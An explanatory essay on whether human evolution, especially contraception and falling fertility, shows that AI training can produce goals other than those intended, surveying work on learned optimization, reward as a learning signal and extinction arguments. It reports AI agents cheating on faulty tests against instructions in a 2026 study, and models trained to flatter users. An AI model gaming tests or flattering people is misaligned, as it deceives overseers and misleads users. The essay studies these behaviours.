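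*Low Fertility Increases Descendant Socioeconomic Position but Reduces Long-Term Fitness in a Modern Post-Industrial Society* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) tested whether parents leave more descendants in the long run by having fewer children and investing more in each. The study followed about 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929, together with their descendants. Children from small families did better at school and earned more, but they did not have enough extra children to make up for the smaller start, so people who had fewer children also had fewer great-grandchildren. In that population at least, having a small family reduced fitness, which makes it hard to explain as a long-term strategy for spreading genes.

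Selection has not stopped, however. Some people still have many more children than others, and part of the difference is genetic. *Evidence for Evolution in Response to Natural Selection in a Contemporary Human Population* (Milot et al., 2011) studied women on a Canadian island who married between 1799 and 1940. Their average age at first birth fell from about 26 to 22, and the paper attributed much of the change to genes. These women had little access to modern birth control. In the United States, *Genetic Evidence for Natural Selection in Humans* (Beauchamp, 2016) found that people with genetic variants linked to longer education tend to have slightly fewer children. The paper estimated that this reduces schooling by about six weeks per generation, which is tiny compared with the rise in actual schooling.

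Contraception may have made the wish for children a new target of selection. When sex was enough to produce children, a strong wish for them did little to increase their number. Now that people can choose, those who want large families have more descendants, and any genes that contribute to this wish should spread. Collins and Page (2019), in *The Heritability of Fertility Makes World Population Stabilization Unlikely in the Foreseeable Future*, argue that birth rates will eventually rise again for this reason. The logic is sound, but the timing is very uncertain. The contraceptive pill has existed for less than three generations, which is very little time for selection, and social change could easily outweigh the effect.

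The human population grew from about one billion in 1800 to eight billion in 2022, which is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that people's pursuit of reward has already ruined the species. But this growth doesn't show whether people are doing what would best spread their own genes. Most of it came from a fall in deaths, while births per woman were also falling. The United Nations expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then begin to decline.

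## What AI researchers infer from human evolution

AI safety researchers often cite contraception as a warning about the systems they build. Russell used evolution to explain why an animal's reward signal has to track fitness at least roughly. Others use the same history to argue that a trained mind can end up pursuing something its training never aimed at. The argument has four steps:

1. Selection favoured whatever spread genes.
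2. It produced people who want other things, such as sweet food, sex and friendship, and who keep pursuing them when this no longer spreads their genes.
3. AI training resembles selection, because it keeps whatever scores well without anyone specifying what the finished system should want.
4. So an AI trained towards one goal may come to want another, and the difference may not show until its circumstances change.

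Here, an AI "wants" something if it steers towards that thing in many different situations, whether or not it feels anything. The evidence for the first two steps is fairly good, and most of the dispute is about the third.

A modern AI system is a neural network with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. A method called *gradient descent* calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the network's score, then adjusts them all slightly to improve the score. After enough rounds the network does well, but nobody has decided how it does so.

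### From red doors to squirrels

Much of the argument's vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an *optimizer* as a system that searches through possible plans or designs for those that best meet an objective it contains. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Training may produce a network that does search, in which case the training process and the network are both optimizers, and their objectives can differ.

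In one example, an agent learns to navigate mazes and scores a point whenever it reaches a door. All the doors in training are red. An agent whose goal is to reach doors gets the same score as one whose goal is to reach red things, so training doesn't favor either goal. If the doors are later blue and other objects are red, the second agent will skilfully navigate to those objects instead of the doors.

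Hubinger and colleagues compare evolution to training and human brains to the trained network. People can plan, so they do things that selection never tested, such as building computers. They may also plan well for goals that lower their fitness, such as a life without children. In a footnote, the researchers say they don't expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny. They offer it as an illustration and, to some extent, an "existence proof". That seems about right, since a single case can show that goals can diverge from what selection favored, but not how often to expect it.

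Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on the analogy more heavily in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, begins with squirrels. A squirrel hides nuts out of an inborn urge, plausibly without knowing that this will provide food later. Selection could in principle have produced a squirrel that stored food as part of a plan to spread its genes, but squirrels' ancestors had to survive the winter long before they had a brain capable of such a plan. The simple urge evolved first, which fits Samuelson and Swinkels's point that likings are easier to inherit than beliefs.

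Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradient descent also tends to favour whatever improves behaviour soonest. Their example is flattery. Training often rewarded language models for flattering users, and it couldn't clearly distinguish helping users from getting them to say they had been helped. The models ended up with something like an urge to flatter, and they kept flattering even users at risk of psychosis.

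The book concludes that a far more capable AI would steer towards something nobody intended and that human extinction would be a side effect. That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence from evolution. Humans did come to want things other than what selection favoured, but for an AI to cause extinction, its goals would also have to diverge greatly from the intended ones, and people would have to fail to correct them before it became too powerful to stop.

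*If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), on the blog Overcoming Bias, sums up the book's argument as the claim that nobody could have predicted ice cream, sucralose or sex with contraception just from knowing that selection had produced a mind. Kanagawa and Doya's simulated prey support this, since the same settings produced both fearful and fearless animals. But the difficulty of the prediction depends on what else one knows. Someone who knew which molecules bind to the sweet receptor could have predicted that people would enjoy aspartame. The argument is therefore stronger if nobody understands how the AI works internally.

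### Was fitness ever the target?

Some critics reject the first step, arguing that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and that selection has no constant target. In a sooty city, dark moths survive better because birds overlook them, and when the air clears, pale moths do. If someone bred moths for paleness, the genes for it would have the highest fitness, but it would be odd to say the breeder was aiming at fitness. On this view, selection favoured people who wanted sex, children, status and much else, and people still want these things. Someone who chooses a career over a third child is weighing these inherited desires against each other. If so, an AI trained consistently towards one goal might keep it more reliably than people keep the wish for children.

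dynomight, in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, replies with the case of someone who is great at making attractive people laugh but never has children. The genes behind this talent won't spread, so selection doesn't favour the talent for its own sake. The same reply works for the moths. Each change of colour went in the direction that helped them survive and breed, which explains the changes better than any list of colours.

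The reply seems right about selection, but the critics have a point about people. Our desires are old, and it is mainly their consequences that have changed. This narrows the prediction for AI, because a trained system should come to want something that regularly accompanied high scores in training. Whether that is reassuring depends, for example, on whether the high scores went with good code or with code that only looked good to a hurried reviewer.

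Most people also still care about children, but *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* argues that this may not be close enough to wanting fitness. Its reason is that the best option by a given standard is often an extreme one, and similar standards can differ greatly at extremes, as taste and nourishment did with the decoy food.

### Who chooses the data and the rewards?

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputes the third step. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly increase and the methods that kept its behaviour in line stop working, as supposedly happened when human abilities grew rapidly.

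Pope objects that evolution works on two levels. Genes set up a reward function and a way of learning, and each brain then learns for a lifetime. If a brain changes twice a second, it goes through about 1.2 billion learning steps in a 20-year generation, while selection takes one. Nearly all of this learning was lost when the learner died, until culture let people pass some of it on. Even if they passed on only one part in 10,000, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as the genes. Pope thinks this explains the leap in human abilities, and that AI training has no comparable loss of learning to fix.

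On values, he argues that each person starts with a fresh brain and learns in the surroundings they are born into, so ancient and modern people are more like two training runs on different data than one system trained in ancestral surroundings and then released into modern ones. He adds that to repeat evolution's result, a developer would have to create an inner learner whose reward leaves out human values, give it billions of times more learning than the outer process, and let it run without supervision.

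Developers can instead choose the training data and change the rewards as they go. In the maze example, they could put a blue door in one maze in a hundred, provided they thought of blue doors beforehand. An agent that headed for red things would fail in those mazes, and gradient descent could then correct it.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that Pope's standard would rule out most comparisons with the past, because the mechanisms nearly always differ in some known way. This is fair, but it only justifies using evolution as weak evidence. A better reply is that one part of a person, the inherited reward function, does go from old surroundings into new ones without retraining. It evolved long before artificial sweeteners existed.

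AI training can have the same weakness. Developers often train a second network to predict which answers people will approve of, and use its predictions as the reward. If the AI then learns to give answers unlike any that people rated, the predictions may be badly wrong.

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the two processes differ, but they find the differences worrying. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* points out that gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly, whereas selection has to fit everything into a genome of 3 billion DNA bases, or about 750 megabytes, so it strongly favours simple solutions. A simple way to make our ancestors look like good friends was to make them good friends. A large network has room for an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it could learn to sound friendly without being friendly. If this is right, finer control over behaviour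 doesn't necessarily bring finer control over goals. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that their account of how friendship evolved is partly guesswork, so it is a better reason for doubt than for any firm prediction.

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* compares AI training to selective breeding, in which breeders choose a trait and can change course if they dislike the result. Even breeders can get a trait they didn't choose. Hamlin and colleagues tried to breed flies that learned better and got flies that climbed better. They discovered this because they could measure climbing and learning separately. Measuring an AI's goals separately from how well it behaves during tests is much harder.

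### Is a large population a success?

Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), accepts the comparison with evolution but thinks it supports optimism. He estimates that humans have been more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species, measured by the number of copies of their genes. If intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, he would expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations built by other animals, and there are none. He adds that some people consciously want descendants, and that they would become more common if everyone else's motives stopped leading them to reproduce.

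Readers of his essay replied that selection favours genes that become more common than their rivals, rather than large populations, even if the species suffers. Suppose a gene gives its carriers 10 per cent more offspring than other individuals, but also cuts everyone's offspring by 20 per cent once the whole population carries it. The gene will still spread to everyone, and a previously stable population will then shrink by 12 per cent per generation (1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88). By the standard of outcompeting rival genes, people who could raise six children but choose to have one fall well short, however large the human population is.

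Cannell answers that humans are not a failure by any reasonable measure. He is right that evolution provides no example of total failure, which is the outcome Yudkowsky and Soares fear from AI. But population growth that came mostly from falling deaths is weak evidence that people's wants track fitness. The sample is also biased, as Cannell acknowledges, because only a species that has survived can judge its own success.

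### Does a learner want its reward?

In his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that a system trained by reinforcement learning need not want reward. When someone bites into a pizza, the reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to the bite, and few of those thoughts were about reward. They might include noticing that the shop was nearby or looking forward to seeing friends.

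An AI that gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin should likewise develop habits of spotting rubbish and throwing it away. If it later discovers a button that delivers reward directly, it has no habit of trying to get the button pressed. It may even avoid the button, because it can predict that pressing the button would turn it into a system that no longer collects rubbish.

One of the simplest learning methods shows the point in its formula:

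change in a parameter = step size × reward × direction

A reward changes an agent in the direction that makes the action it just took more likely. Suppose an agent presses a lever half the time. With a suitable step size, a reward of 1 raises the chance that it will press again to 55 per cent, and a reward of 2 raises it to about 60 per cent. If the agent never presses the lever, even an enormous reward for pressing it changes nothing. In a note added to his review of Russell's book, Turner compares reward to a learning rate, since it controls how much each experience changes the learner.

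Some theorems guarantee that a learner will end up with the behaviour that brings the most reward. Turner points out that if these applied to people, anyone would eventually cross the world to take cocaine, provided it was rewarding enough. But the theorems assume a far more complete search than any real learner carries out. A person can know that a drug would strongly excite their reward system and still decline it, because they have come to value other things. Thorndike's cats also fit Turner's account. Pleasure stamped in the clawing at the loop, but a cat could learn this without having pleasure as its aim.

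This partly supports the warning from evolution. Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, just as selecting for fitness did not produce people who want fitness. But his argument also gives less reason for the familiar fear that a trained AI will naturally try to seize control of its own reward.

Turner restricts the claim to methods that adjust behaviour directly. An agent designed to search for the plan with the highest predicted reward would pursue reward. He also accepts that some people care about reward for its own sake, and the woman with an electrode in her thalamus neglected nearly everything else to seek it. In 2025 he added that he had overlooked the fact that language models learn from a vast amount of text before any reinforcement learning begins. They may therefore already be able to reason about what would earn a high score,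 and reward can then strengthen that reasoning.

### Genes, reward function or learned values?

Many of these disagreements depend on which part of the biological case corresponds to which part of AI training. The parts can be matched in at least two ways.

| In biology | If selection is like gradient descent | If learning during life is like gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Developers revising their methods from one system to the next |
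| Genes | The network's parameters | The starting network and the learning method |
| Inherited reward function | Goals inside the trained network | The score that developers use in training |
| Learning during life | Whatever the system learns after training | Gradient descent |
| Learned values | Goals that form after training | Goals inside the trained network |

Hubinger and colleagues treat natural selection as the analogue of gradient descent, as do Yudkowsky and Soares. On that reading, an AI's goals can differ from its training score for the same reason that a liking for sweetness differs from a wish for descendants. A better-designed score would help only partly, because the difference arises inside the network.

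Gradient descent is more like learning during life than like evolution, because a trained network's parameters contain everything it has learned, whereas genes don't contain learned values. If the analogy holds, training can fail in two ways. The score can fail to measure what the developers intended, just as sweetness is an unreliable sign of nourishment, or the network can learn goals that differ from the score, just as a person can turn down cocaine even though it would trigger their reward signal. Sweeteners and contraception are mostly evidence of the first problem, since the people who use them still get what their brains reward.

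Developers can work on the first problem, since they can change a score within days, whereas selection takes many generations to correct a reward function. But they have to notice the fault first, and they have little reason to look for one when a system does well by the wrong score. The other comparison becomes more relevant when a system keeps adapting after training, for example by reading what other AI agents have done.

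### Agents that cheat on a faulty test

Experiments on AI systems can test some of these claims without relying on an analogy. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed. The instructions told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete a task, and not to work around the tests. An agent could pass only by breaking this rule, for example by writing code that returned whatever the faulty test expected. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which is a form of proxy failure.

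The study comprised 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The table gives results for the model that Vaid tested most.

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Working alone, told that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| Saw only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| Saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| Saw a cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

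Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70 per cent, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39 against 32 per cent.

These results show that capable AI systems will often pursue a score at the expense of the goal it stands for, even when their instructions forbid it. They don't show how the tendency arose. The agents' parameters stayed fixed during the experiments, so neither gradient descent nor anything like selection took place. The cheating spread by example, which is closer to human culture than to evolution. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks.

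The cheating also does not look much like a squirrel's fixed urge to hide nuts. One sentence about how the system accepted code raised the cheating rate among lone agents to 44 per cent, and agents that copied a teammate's cheat often said they did so because it had been accepted. Vaid suggests that the agents took acceptance as permission, though a teammate's cheat also showed them a method that worked.

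The models differed widely too. Claude Opus 5.5, the only model from Anthropic in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid thinks differences in training may partly explain this. If so, developers have more influence over such behaviour than the comparison with natural selection suggests.
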